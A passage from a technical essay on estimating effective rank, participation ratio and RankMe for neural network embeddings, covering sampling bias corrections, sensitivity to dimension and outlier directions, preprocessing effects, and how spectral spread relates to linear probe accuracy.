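where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of embedding i and ‖XᵀX‖² is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀX. Without the subtracted terms, this is the ordinary participation ratio. Subtracting Σ‖xᵢ‖⁴ removes the self-pairs from both the numerator and the denominator.

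A sample of 100 isotropic embeddings contains 4,950 different pairs, enough to estimate the average squared inner product to within about 2%, so the corrected ratio is close to 1,000, while the plug-in ratio is 91. The correction works less well on trained embeddings, because a few that lie far out along a dominant direction can affect many pairs at once.

Real embeddings rarely have mean zero, and subtracting the sample mean makes each centred embedding depend slightly on all the others. To account for this, Chun and colleagues expand the centred formula into separate averages over two, three or four different inputs, so their estimator needs at least four inputs. They compute each average by summing over all combinations and then removing those that repeat an input. With thousands of inputs, subtracting the sample mean first and using the shorter formula above gives nearly the same result.

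A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. To first order, the plug-in estimate has this bias plus another of about −γ(γ − 1)/(Nψ) when every feature is observed, where γ is the true ratio. With N = 10,000 inputs and ψ = 1, the additional bias is about −1 if γ is 100 and about −100 if γ is 1,000. The correction therefore matters most for networks whose embeddings are widely spread.

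Brain recordings also contain noise, which adds variance in many directions and tends to raise the participation ratio. If each image is shown twice, the estimator can multiply responses from the first showing by responses from the second. Noise that is independent between the two showings then cancels on average, but slow drift that affects both does not. Noise that several neurons share within one showing can also remain, because the denominator multiplies two neurons' responses from the same showing. These problems don't arise for a frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input.

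Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data with a true dimension of 50 and noise of variance 0.2. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, then varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across wide ranges of both, with a very small bias when either number was very low.

They then averaged over 50 to 500 random subsets of four datasets recorded from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and humans. Correcting only for the number of images gave an estimate that barely changed with that number but still changed with the number of neurons. Correcting only for the number of neurons did the opposite, and correcting for both gave the most stable estimate. Stability alone would be weak evidence, since a formula that always returned the same number would also be stable, but the artificial data show that the estimator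 can also find the right answer.

Their test on the language model Llama 3 is closest to the problem of frozen features. They ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through the model and kept the 4096-dimensional embedding of each sentence's last token. They observed every feature, so correcting for features made almost no difference, and correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both. They also compared layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. A plug-in ratio from 48 sentences cannot exceed 47, but like the corrected ratio, it broadly rose towards the middle layers and then fell. It missed finer differences between layers.

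### The entropy version

Entropy effective rank and RankMe are biased and also capped at min(N, d), so 500 images cannot give a RankMe much above 500. Garrido and colleagues use 25,600 images. In their tests of different sample sizes on 2048-dimensional outputs, 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final value for both SimCLR and VICReg. RankMe converged more slowly than a count of the singular values above a threshold, because it also depends on how even those values are.

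The "final value" in such a test also comes from a finite sample, so it may be too low. For isotropic data with 2,048 dimensions, the estimated entropy effective rank would be about 1,849 from 10,000 samples and 1,968 from 25,600. The smaller sample's estimate is 94% of the larger one's but only 90% of the true value, 2,048.

Thilak and colleagues checked whether sample size affects how RankMe orders models, which is mostly what researchers want from it. They studied I-JEPA and data2vec, two methods that train a network by hiding parts of its input, both with 768-dimensional features. For an I-JEPA model, RankMe computed on 10,000 images was more than 99% of the highest value they found using up to 25,600 images. They then computed Kendall's tau between RankMe and linear probe accuracy at both sample sizes.

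| Models | Tau, 10,000 images | Tau, 25,600 images |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied on a grid | 0.5830 | 0.5829 |
| I-JEPA, settings chosen at random | 0.8314 | 0.8308 |
| data2vec, settings varied on a grid | 0.2238 | 0.2216 |

Both sample sizes also led to the same choice of models. The low value for data2vec therefore has little to do with using only 10,000 images. This is good evidence that 10,000 images are enough to rank models with 768-dimensional features by RankMe, but it doesn't show that they are enough for much wider features.

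In the isotropic table, the entropy effective rank is closer to the true value than the participation ratio at every sample size. The participation ratio can be more accurate when the spectrum has a long tail of weak directions. For example, if one direction has half the variance and 10,000 others share the rest equally, the true participation ratio is 4.0 and the true entropy effective rank is 200. A sample of 1,000 gives a participation ratio of about 4.0 but an entropy effective rank of only about 62. The weak directions hardly affect the participation ratio, but they greatly increase the entropy effective rank, and 1,000 samples can span at most 1,000 dimensions.

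In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) found a similar contrast for the Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of generated images or texts is. With cosine similarity, the Vendi score is the entropy effective rank of embeddings scaled to unit length but not centred. For 768-dimensional embeddings of ImageNet photographs, this score had almost converged by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian similarity function, which corresponds to infinitely many features, it was still growing substantially at 20,000. A version that uses the participation ratio's formula nearly converged with fewer than 10,000 samples with both similarity functions.

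They also prove that the participation-ratio version converges for any similarity function, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The difference comes from how each formula treats small shares. A share p contributes −p log p to the entropy, and the slope of that function grows without limit as p approaches zero, so small errors in thousands of tiny shares can add up to a large error in the entropy. The participation ratio squares each share, which makes those errors negligible.

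Effective rank, the entropy-based measure, seems to have no comparable bias correction. Leaving out self-pairs works for the participation ratio because its numerator and denominator are averages of products of embedding values. The entropy involves a logarithm, which no finite set of such averages reproduces exactly. Chun and colleagues point out that the same approach can estimate higher moments of the spectrum, such as the sum of the cubed eigenvalues. One could approximate the entropy from several moments, but its terms, −p log p, are hardest to approximate near p = 0, where the weak directions are.

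Ospanov and Farnia instead keep only the t largest eigenvalues and divide the remaining variance equally among them. The resulting score converges with a number of samples proportional to t, but it differs from the original score whenever the embeddings vary along more than t directions.

A formula for the bias would allow a direct correction. *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026), a preprint about when extra labels stop improving a classifier, gives a bias proportional to 1/N. Its coefficient depends on the entire true spectrum, which the researcher doesn't know. The coefficient is also unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because it includes divisions by the differences between eigenvalue shares. The preprint calls for some caution because it wrongly claims that no invertible linear map changes effective rank, but its result for the isotropic case is sound. The bias in that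 case is about −d²/2N, or −50 for 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, which agrees with the 951 in the table.

When the bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, a rough correction is possible without knowing the spectrum. It doubles the effective rank measured on all N inputs and subtracts the average effective rank measured on random halves of them. For the isotropic data, samples of 10,000 and 5,000 give 951 and 905, and the corrected value is 998. Samples of 500 and 250 give 389 and 221, and the corrected value is only 558. The correction cannot recover directions that a small sample has mostly missed.

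### Computing cost

Using more images takes longer mainly because the network has to process them. Thilak and colleagues timed RankMe for 10,000 images with an I-JEPA model. Extracting the features took 11.29 seconds on one GPU, while calculating RankMe took a median of 0.38 seconds on a CPU.

The Vendi score is typically computed from an N-by-N similarity matrix, and the time needed to find its eigenvalues grows as N³. Ospanov and Farnia say that this usually limits researchers to 20,000 samples. When the similarities are dot products between embeddings, the d-by-d matrix XᵀX has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Forming it takes about Nd² multiplications, and finding its eigenvalues takes on the order of d³ more. With 25,600 embeddings of 2048 dimensions, using the N-by-N matrix takes roughly 150 times as many operations. A program can also build XᵀX one batch at a time, without holding all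 the embeddings in memory.

The corrected participation ratio takes little more computation than the plug-in estimate. Its short formula needs only XᵀX, the squared lengths and their squares, and the full version's running time grows at the same rate as the plug-in method's.

### A procedure for comparing models

Models are best compared by running the same set of inputs through each one. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of long-term brain recordings, does something similar when comparing effective rank across days, using an equal number of trials from each day so that the trial count cannot cause the differences. For the participation ratio, one can use the corrected formula or at least 19 times as many inputs as the largest true ratio one expects. That many inputs keeps the bias near 5% if the embeddings are about equally long. For the entropy version, using ten times as many inputs as the embedding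 has dimensions gives a similar bias in the isotropic case.

To check whether the sample is large enough, one can compute the measure on random subsets of, say, an eighth, a quarter and a half of the inputs, and plot the results with the value for the full set. If the curve is still rising at the full set, the value is too low and should be reported with the sample size N. For ranking models, it matters more whether their curves cross. If they do, the ranking depends on the sample size, and a larger sample is needed to settle it.

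The inputs should be independent. A vision transformer produces a separate embedding for each patch of an image, so 50 images with 196 patches each give 9,800 embeddings. If patches from the same image had nearly identical embeddings, the sample would be equivalent to only about 50 inputs, and no measure could go much above 50. Taking one embedding per image avoids the problem, much as Chun and colleagues took one per sentence. To study the patches themselves, it is better to use many images with a few patches from each, and to leave out all pairs from the same image when correcting the participation ratio.

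Finally, estimate the random error. The usual bootstrap, which draws N inputs with replacement, is a poor choice here because it creates duplicates. These act as extra self-pairs and roughly double the bias term, so a plug-in ratio of 500 in the isotropic example would fall to about 333 in the bootstrap samples. A safer method is to divide the inputs into g equal groups, such as 20, and recompute the measure g times, leaving out a different group each time. If the results are θ₁, …, θ_g with mean θ̄, the standard error is

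√[((g − 1)/g) × Σ(θₖ − θ̄)²].

Patches from one image should go in the same group. A comparison of two models should apply the formula to the difference between their values in each round, because some chance variation in the inputs affects both models and cancels out.

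## How dimension, outliers and weak directions change the result

Even if unlimited inputs removed the sampling bias, effective rank and participation ratio would still depend on properties of the spectrum such as the number of dimensions, a few very large variances and a long tail of tiny ones. These properties may have little to do with how useful the embeddings are. The examples below assume the spectrum is known exactly, because sampling would make these effects harder to see.

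### Dimension

Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/d. Raising d from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 9,000 directions, each with less than a thousandth of the largest variance.

| Measure | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 | Share of d at 1,000 | Share of d at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 7.5 | 9.8 | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 58 | 3.4% | 0.58% |
| Entropy effective rank | 180 | 740 | 18% | 7.4% |
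| RankMe (centred data) | 787 | 7,575 | 79% | 76% |

The new directions raise the total variance from 7.5 to 9.8 but the sum of the squared eigenvalues only from 1.644 to 1.645. The participation ratio therefore grows only with the square of the total variance, or roughly as (log d)². The entropy effective rank grows roughly as √d × log d. RankMe grows almost in proportion to d because it uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which decay slowly.

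A wide network can thus score higher than a narrow one just because it has a longer tail of weak directions. Dividing by d fully corrects for width when all directions have equal variance. In the table, it works fairly well for RankMe but overcorrects the other measures. The participation ratio divided by d falls almost sixfold, even though the wider embeddings have every direction of the narrower ones and 9,000 more.

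Adding 1,536 constant features to a 512-dimensional embedding changes no distance between embeddings and gives a linear classifier no new information. Effective rank and participation ratio, computed on centred embeddings, also stay the same, but dividing either one by the dimension d now gives a quarter of the earlier value.

Arputharaj and colleagues tested dividing by d on synthetic spectra, so that no network or dataset would confound the comparison. They set λᵢ proportional to i^(−α), sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and varied α from −2 to 2 and d from 100 to 5,000. At α = 0, all eigenvalues are equal. A positive α gives a steep fall and then a long tail, while a negative α gives a nearly flat spectrum that drops sharply at the end. They computed RankMe, stable rank and the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest), but not participation ratio.

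RankMe and stable rank both peaked at α = 0 for every d. After division by d, neither changed with d for α ≤ 0, but both still fell as d grew for α > 0. Stable rank was more sensitive than RankMe to α near zero. The condition number can't distinguish α from −α because the ratio of the largest value to the smallest is the same for both.

Stable rank's share still depends on d much more than RankMe's does. At α = 1, the formulas give RankMe a share of 84% at d = 100 and 76% at d = 5,000, while stable rank's share falls from 5.2% to 0.18%. At α = −1, the shares are about 93% for RankMe and 50% for stable rank at any large d.

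Dividing by d is safe for the synthetic spectra with negative α, and Arputharaj and colleagues find that the spectra of real vision networks with 1,000 to 1,024 dimensions resemble these. But this is a visual comparison of networks of nearly equal width, so it can't show how a spectrum changes as a network gets wider.

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained language models of three sizes (70, 130 and 250 million parameters in their base versions) and varied the width of the hidden part of each feed-forward layer from one to eight times that of the model's embeddings. They measured the centred covariance spectrum of the hidden activations. The entropy effective rank grew as width to the power 0.87 to 1.07, and the participation ratio as width to the power 0.41 to 0.60, though with a good deal of scatter around the fitted curves. As a share of width, the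 entropy effective rank therefore stayed roughly constant as the layers widened, while the participation ratio fell.

Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds directions with little variance. That seems right, but it need not mean that wider layers use their space differently. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), with α between 1/2 and 1. As the width d grows, the sum of squared eigenvalues approaches a constant, while the sum of the eigenvalues grows as d^(1−α). The participation ratio then grows as d^(2−2α), and the entropy effective rank grows in proportion to d. With α = 0.75, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, close to the measured ones. Extending the same decay curve to more dimensions would therefore be enough to make the participation ratio fall as a share of d.

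The count and the share can also move in opposite directions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the participation formula to individual neurons in a network that learns modular addition. Widening the hidden layer from 128 to 512 neurons raised the effective number of neurons from 101 to 205 but lowered the share in use from 79% to 40%. A researcher deciding whether to shrink the layer would want the share. There is more reason to use the count for predicting a classifier's accuracy, because unused dimensions don't remove anything from the others. But neither is a safe default. In a study of 260 vision models by Arputharaj and colleagues, dividing RankMe by d reversed the sign of its correlation with accuracy on some datasets.

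Dividing the participation ratio (PR) by the embedding dimension d gives a share whose lower limit depends on d. Embeddings that have collapsed to a single line have a PR of 1, so their share is 1/768 in a 768-dimensional network and 1/4096 in a 4096-dimensional one. Jha and Reagen instead use (PR − 1)/(d − 1), which runs from 0 to 1 at every width.

### One large direction, or many small ones

The next table shows the effect of changing two simple spectra. In the first, one of the 100 variances rises from 1 to 100. In the second, 990 weak directions, each with a variance of 0.001, are added to ten directions that each have a variance of 1.

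| Measure | 100 of 1 | 99 of 1, one of 100 | 10 of 1 | 10 of 1, 990 of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 11.0 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 3.9 | 10 | 12.1 |
| Entropy effective rank | 100 | 19.7 | 10 | 20.5 |
| RankMe (centred data) | 100 | 88 | 10 | 566 |

The large direction has just over half the variance. The participation ratio never exceeds the square of the stable rank, so a direction with share s of the variance limits it to 1/s². A share of one half limits it to 4, however many other directions there are. The entropy effective rank has no such limit. If one direction has exactly half the variance and n others share the rest equally, the entropy effective rank is 2√n, or about 20 for n = 99. RankMe hardly changes because the large direction's singular value is 10, only 9% of the sum of 109.

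In the second case, the floor of 990 weak directions has 9% of the variance. It raises the participation ratio by a fifth, and spreading the same 9% over more directions would barely raise it further. The entropy effective rank doubles. RankMe becomes more than 50 times as large because the weak directions' singular values, about 0.032 each, add up to 31, compared with 10 for the strong directions.

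Participation ratio therefore reacts most to large directions and RankMe most to small ones, with entropy effective rank in between. For the ten strong directions with their weak floor, RankMe is 566 and the participation ratio is 12.1, while both are 100 for 100 equal directions. Entropy effective rank has a different weakness, since it is about 20 for two very different spectra.

Increasing a direction's variance raises the participation ratio (PR) or the entropy effective rank (erank) if the direction's share of the total variance, pᵢ, is below the reciprocal of that measure, and lowers it if the share is above. This follows from the derivatives with respect to log λᵢ, which are 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ·PR) for log PR and pᵢ·log(1/(pᵢ·erank)) for log erank. When the participation ratio is 20, for example, adding variance to any direction that already has more than 5% of the total lowers the ratio.

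Effective rank and participation ratio ignore total variance, so weak directions can make tightly clustered embeddings look widely spread. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compares language models' metaphors on twelve topics. Within single models, the metaphors about time were the most alike, with the lowest total variance of embeddings. Of all the metaphors about time, 80% compared it to a river. Yet by effective rank and participation ratio, time was among the two most widely spread topics. The little variation that remained around "river" was spread across many directions, and both measures depend only on how evenly the variation is spread.

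However, some weak directions may contain useful information. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) measured the tail separately by fitting a slope to a band of the centred spectrum, such as the 100th to 200th eigenvalues. Among language models of the same design trained with different batch sizes, those with flatter tails early in training needed less data to reach a target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer models. This evidence concerns training speed rather than the accuracy of frozen features. A single count, such as effective rank, cannot show whether it rose because the tail became flatter or because the largest directions became weaker.

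### Where large directions come from

A shared mean is the simplest cause in uncentred data, and it can be very large. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a median cosine similarity of 0.833 between the embeddings of arbitrary pairs of papers. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity is close to the squared length of the mean. If the average here is near the median, the mean direction accounts for about 83% of the uncentred total, and the participation ratio can't exceed about 1.4. The problem varies greatly in size between models, so centring can change one model's result much more than another's. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that one of six recent language models, GPT-OSS-120B, was about 60 times as anisotropic (unevenly spread across directions) as the next most anisotropic.

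Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also tend to produce embeddings with extreme values in a few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined the 768-dimensional token embeddings of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet on Wikipedia text. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate's squared mean is 32,400, while the average squared values of the other 767 add up to about 460. Without centring, the participation ratio of those embeddings must therefore be below 1.03.

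Centring would remove the 32,400, but these coordinates often vary a great deal as well. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the average cosine similarity and recomputed the similarity of every pair of tokens. In the final layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, so a single coordinate had largely determined which tokens counted as similar.

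The same coordinates may have little effect on the network's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' word predictions hardly changed. The effect was larger in BERT. Extreme coordinates often mattered more than ordinary ones, but not in proportion to their size. The extreme coordinates tended to respond to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a participation ratio dominated by one of them may mostly reflect punctuation and position.

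*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measures this concentration in a larger model by applying the participation formula to the total squared activation of each coordinate. It finds that an ordinary transformer with two billion parameters uses less than 5% of its feed-forward width by about the tenth layer. Applying the same formula to the uncentred eigenvalues would give an equal or lower number, because correlations between coordinates concentrate the squared activation in fewer directions. A high coordinate count therefore doesn't imply a high eigenvalue count. For example, a hundred identical features have a coordinate count of 100 but vary along only one direction.

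Outlying inputs have a similar effect to outlying coordinates. In many language models, the first token of a text has a very large activation in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the largest squared singular value of the matrix of token activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the total squared length of the other tokens' activations, and a the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The total squared length along that direction is M + aR. The largest squared singular value is the greatest such total over all directions, so it is at least M + aR.

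In a 100-token text whose first token has a vector 100 times as long as each of the others, M/R (the first vector's squared length divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths) is about 101. At least 99% of the total squared length then lies along one direction, so the participation ratio can't exceed 1.02. In the six models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted, the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the spectral entropy fell sharply in the same layers. To test the cause, they removed one feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

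Centring barely helps when one embedding lies far from N − 1 others near the origin. If the distant embedding has squared length M, subtracting the mean removes only M/N from the total squared length. Consistent with this, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, centred the token representations of eight language models and still found that the middle layers varied along essentially one direction. Low scores in those layers don't show that the network discarded nearly everything about the text, because the other tokens could still be well spread among themselves.

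The choice of embedding can avoid much of the problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the enlarged first token is highly consistent across inputs. Averaging the tokens of each text therefore adds a nearly constant shift, which centring can remove. If texts differ in length, centring removes the shift only partly, because the first token has a different weight in each average. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues leave out special tokens before averaging, which avoids the shift when the enlarged token is a special token.

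Duplicates create a direction with large variance even when no embedding is unusual. Suppose 90% of the inputs have embeddings spread equally over 100 directions with variance 1, and the other 10% are copies of one input whose embedding has the typical length of 10. The covariance then has 99 eigenvalues of 0.9 and one of 9.9. The participation ratio falls from 100 to 55, the entropy effective rank to 87 and centred RankMe to 98. Copying every input the same number of times would not change these measures, because each embedding would keep the same weight.

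Unequal feature scales can lower the participation ratio even when no inputs are unusual. For example, measuring one of 100 independent, equal-variance features in a unit ten times as small lowers the ratio from 100 to 3.9.

### What each correction repairs and distorts

Researchers have several ways to deal with large directions, but most do harm in other cases. The table gives the participation ratio after each treatment of the two altered spectra, assuming independent, normally distributed features with mean zero. It omits centring, which would have no effect because the features already have mean zero.

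| Treatment | 99 of 1, one of 100 | 10 of 1, 990 of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 12.1 |
| Scale each embedding to length 1 | about 8 | 12.5 |
| Clip each feature at 3 standard deviations | 3.9 | 12.1 |
| Standardise each feature | 100 | 1,000 |
| Remove the largest direction | 99 | 11.1 |
| Remove the ten largest directions | 90 | 990 |

Centring is the safest correction, except when the classifier compares embeddings by angle and receives them uncentred.

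Standardising gives every feature a variance of 1, which removes the effect of arbitrary units and shrinks extreme coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel compared treatments by how well the cosine similarity of two words' embeddings agreed with human ratings of their similarity. Standardising worked best, improving the agreement in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped most models, but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme coordinates vary too much for this to work.

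Standardising can improve similarities without making the count of directions more meaningful. In the table, it gives 990 features that barely vary the same variance as the ten that vary much more, which raises the participation ratio from 12.1 to 1,000. If those 990 features contain only rounding error, the new ratio is meaningless. Standardising also doesn't remove a large direction that comes from correlation between features.

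Scaling each embedding to length 1 is suited to outlying inputs. After scaling, a token embedding that was 1,000 times as long as the others counts no more than they do. The scaling helps only a little when the large direction affects most inputs, as the rise from 3.9 to about 8 shows. It also enlarges embeddings that were close to zero and discards any information in the lengths.

The order of scaling and centring also affects the result. If an extreme coordinate has a mean much larger than its standard deviation, scaling each embedding to unit length before centring removes most of that coordinate's variation, because nearly all the embeddings point along it. Centring first removes the mean but leaves the variation, which may still dominate after scaling. Papers that describe the embeddings only as "normalised and centred" don't make the order clear.

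Clipping extreme values works for rare outliers but soon fails as they become more common. If a fraction f of inputs share one extreme value on a feature and the rest are at zero, the extreme value lies √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from the mean. At f = 10% this distance is exactly 3, so clipping at three standard deviations leaves the value unchanged. Clipping also barely changes a feature whose values are normally distributed with a large spread.

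Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five highest-variance coordinates of each of their eight language models at three standard deviations, and this didn't change the models' order by effective rank or participation ratio. They conclude that the measures don't merely track outlier coordinates. But clipping can leave a coordinate with nearly all its variance, so the order might have stayed the same even if those coordinates had determined it. Removing the coordinates or reducing their variance to the average would be a stronger test. That could well change the result, because the top five held about 19% of the variance on average and as much as 31% in one model.

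Removing the largest principal directions is more drastic. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath proposed this for word embeddings in 2018, after observing that the mean and the top few directions encoded how common a word is rather than what it means. It is hard to choose how many directions to remove. Their rule of thumb is d/100, or seven for a 768-dimensional network, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 in poor agreement with human ratings. For RoBERTa, removing only one worked better. For measuring spread, removing too many is worse than removing too few. Removing ten directions from the spectrum with the weak floor deletes all the strong ones and raises the participation ratio to 990.

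There is little direct evidence on which treatment makes a spread measure better at predicting accuracy. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used two measures to choose a layer from each of seven video and multimodal models, and compared the chosen layer's score with the best layer's. Over 21 comparisons, layers chosen by RankMe on untreated features scored an average of 1.43 percentage points below the best layer, while those chosen by entropy effective rank on centred and standardised features scored 3.99 points below. Always choosing the final layer gave an average gap of 2.49 points. This counts against standardising by default, but the two measures also differ in centring and in whether they square the singular values, so it is unclear which difference caused the gap between them.

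Until such tests exist, it makes sense to centre the embeddings, apply any other preprocessing the classifier will use, and report the largest direction's share of the variance alongside the measure. Recomputing the measure without that direction takes almost no time once the eigenvalues are available. For RankMe and entropy effective rank, one can also drop the weakest directions that together hold, say, 1% of the variance. If either change reorders the models, the original ranking depended on the largest direction or on the weakest ones.

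## What spread can and cannot do for a linear probe

The usual argument that spread helps a linear probe concerns ordinary rank, the number of directions with nonzero variance. Garrido and colleagues build this argument from two older theorems and then extend it to RankMe.

### The argument from rank

The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 limits how closely a matrix of low rank can approximate another matrix. Let Y be the label matrix, with one row per image, one column per class, and a 1 marking the correct class. A linear probe outputs the scores P = ZW + 1bᵀ, where Z holds the embeddings, W the weights and b one intercept per class. If Z has rank R, then P has rank at most R + 1, because the weights cannot create directions and the intercepts add only one. The theorem then says that the total squared error satisfies

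‖Y − P‖² ≥ Σ σᵣ(Y)², summed over r > R + 1,

where σᵣ(Y) is the r-th largest singular value of the label matrix. When N images divide equally among C classes, all C singular values equal √(N/C), so the bound is N(C − R − 1)/C. With 1,000 classes and embeddings of rank 100, even the best probe keeps 90% of the squared error it would have if it output nothing but zeros. The bound reaches zero at R = C − 1, and further rank cannot lower it.

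Cover's 1965 theorem gives the probability that a flat boundary can separate two classes when the labels are random. For N points in R dimensions, with no accidental alignments and each point assigned to a class by a coin toss, this probability equals the chance of getting at most R heads in N − 1 tosses. In 100 dimensions, a separating boundary almost always exists for 150 points, exists half the time for 202, and almost never exists for 300.

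Garrido and colleagues combine these results into the proposition that the maximum training accuracy of a linear probe rises with the rank of the embeddings and, for classification, levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Since RankMe is a smooth version of rank, they conclude that when two models are trained by the same method, the one with the higher RankMe will have the higher training accuracy.

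The plateau comes from the Eckart–Young bound, which describes the best possible rank-R embeddings for the labels. It doesn't follow from Cover's theorem, where extra dimensions keep helping until R = N − 1, while the bound for two classes is already zero at R = 1. Cover's theorem describes how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. For example, a random two-way split of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would practically never be separable in 2,048 dimensions. Probes do well on real labels because the network has already grouped similar images, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

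The step from rank to RankMe is even weaker, because the two can order embeddings differently. Embeddings with 20 directions of equal variance have a rank and a RankMe of 20. Embeddings with ten directions of variance 1 and 990 of variance 10⁻⁸ have a rank of 1,000 but a RankMe of only about 11. The second set is therefore better according to the theorems but worse according to RankMe.

Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition covers only training accuracy on projector outputs. To extend it to encoder features and new datasets, they need three more assumptions: that probes don't overfit, that accuracy on projector outputs and on encoder features rise together, and that a model with a higher rank on its training dataset also has a higher rank on other datasets. They checked all three on their own models. Ranks on different datasets had a correlation above 0.99, though the relationship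 was less clear for Stanford Cars, whose images have little in common with ImageNet's. These checks make the extension reasonable for similar models, but the argument still lacks a link between rank and RankMe.

### A thousand classes in two dimensions

Even for exact rank, the bound limits squared error rather than accuracy. A probe classifies an example correctly whenever the correct class has the highest score, no matter how small the margin.

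Suppose the means of C classes are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each class's mean is also its weight vector. An embedding at its class mean scores 1 for that class and the cosine of a nonzero angle, which is less than 1, for every other class, so the probe classifies it correctly. Least-squares regression finds the same classifier. With 1,000 classes, it gives the correct class a score of 0.003 and its neighbours very slightly less. The probe is 100% accurate at the class means, but 99.7% of the squared error remains, exactly as the bound requires.

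Two dimensions cannot provide much room between the classes. The table compares the circle with the most even arrangement possible in C − 1 dimensions, again with class means of length 1.

| Classes | Distance from mean to nearest boundary, circle | Same distance, C − 1 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.711 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.707 |

If embeddings scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, a probe for 1,000 classes is right about 2.5% of the time when the means lie on the circle and almost always when they spread across 999 dimensions. This is a better argument for spread than the rank bound, but it applies only to directions that separate class means, and a covariance spectrum computed without labels can't identify those directions.

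The difference between squared error and accuracy matters for datasets with many classes, such as iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142. If its classes were equally common, a probe on 2,048 features would have to leave 75% of the squared error. The best accuracy in Garrido and colleagues' hyperparameter comparison on this dataset was 46.3%, but the bound allows much higher accuracy.

### Changing the spectrum without changing the probe

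Thilak and colleagues object that a simple linear map can alter the covariance spectrum arbitrarily. Suppose we replace the embeddings Z with ZA, where A is any invertible matrix. A probe that had weights W can then use A⁻¹W and produce the same scores, because ZA·A⁻¹W = ZW. The best fit of an unregularised probe therefore gives the same scores as before on both training and test images.

Rescaling every principal direction to variance 1 raises effective rank and participation ratio to their maximum without improving the best fit a linear probe can achieve. Multiplying one of 100 equal-variance directions by 1,000 lowers both measures almost to 1 without worsening that fit. Only exact rank avoids this problem, because no linear map can restore a missing direction.

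Thilak and colleagues add that even a random mapping can have a high effective rank. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* tests random features on the task of classifying people from brain scans, using correlations between the activity of different brain regions. It reports the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. For predicting sex, the real features gave 0.914, and random Gaussian features of the same dimension gave 0.531.

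A thought experiment in *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) is more decisive because it keeps the spectrum exactly fixed. Suppose we shuffle the embeddings so that each image gets another image's embedding. The set of points stays the same, and so does every measure of its spread, but the embeddings no longer carry any information about the labels.

### Where the spectrum matters: penalties and short training

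The linear-map objection assumes the probe can use weights of any size. Many probes can't, because their training penalises large weights or stops early. Both restrictions favour directions with high variance.

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus c times the sum of the squared weights. Centred features are uncorrelated along their principal directions, so the problem splits into one small problem per direction. If direction i has variance λᵢ and its best weight without a penalty is aᵢ, the part of the loss that depends on wᵢ is

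λᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)² + cwᵢ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

wᵢ = aᵢ × λᵢ / (λᵢ + c).

The penalty therefore shrinks each weight by a factor of eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + penalty). The part of the labels that direction i could have explained remains unexplained in the proportion (c / (λᵢ + c))². With c = 0.1:

| Variance of direction | Share of weight kept | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.6% | 0.06% |
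| 1 | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 98% |

In an embedding with two directions of variance 1 and 0.01, a penalised probe misses 0.8% of what it could have explained if the labels depend only on the strong direction, and 83% if they depend only on the weak one. Dividing the same total variance equally between the directions makes the loss 2.7% in both cases. Spread therefore makes a penalised probe slightly worse when the labels follow the strong directions and much better when they don't.

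Stopping early has a similar effect. When gradient descent starts from zero weights, it learns a share 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of aᵢ in t steps of size η. With η = 0.1, after 100 steps it has learned more than 99.9% of the weight for a direction of variance 1, but only 9.5% for a direction of variance 0.01, which needs about 100 times as many steps to reach the same share.

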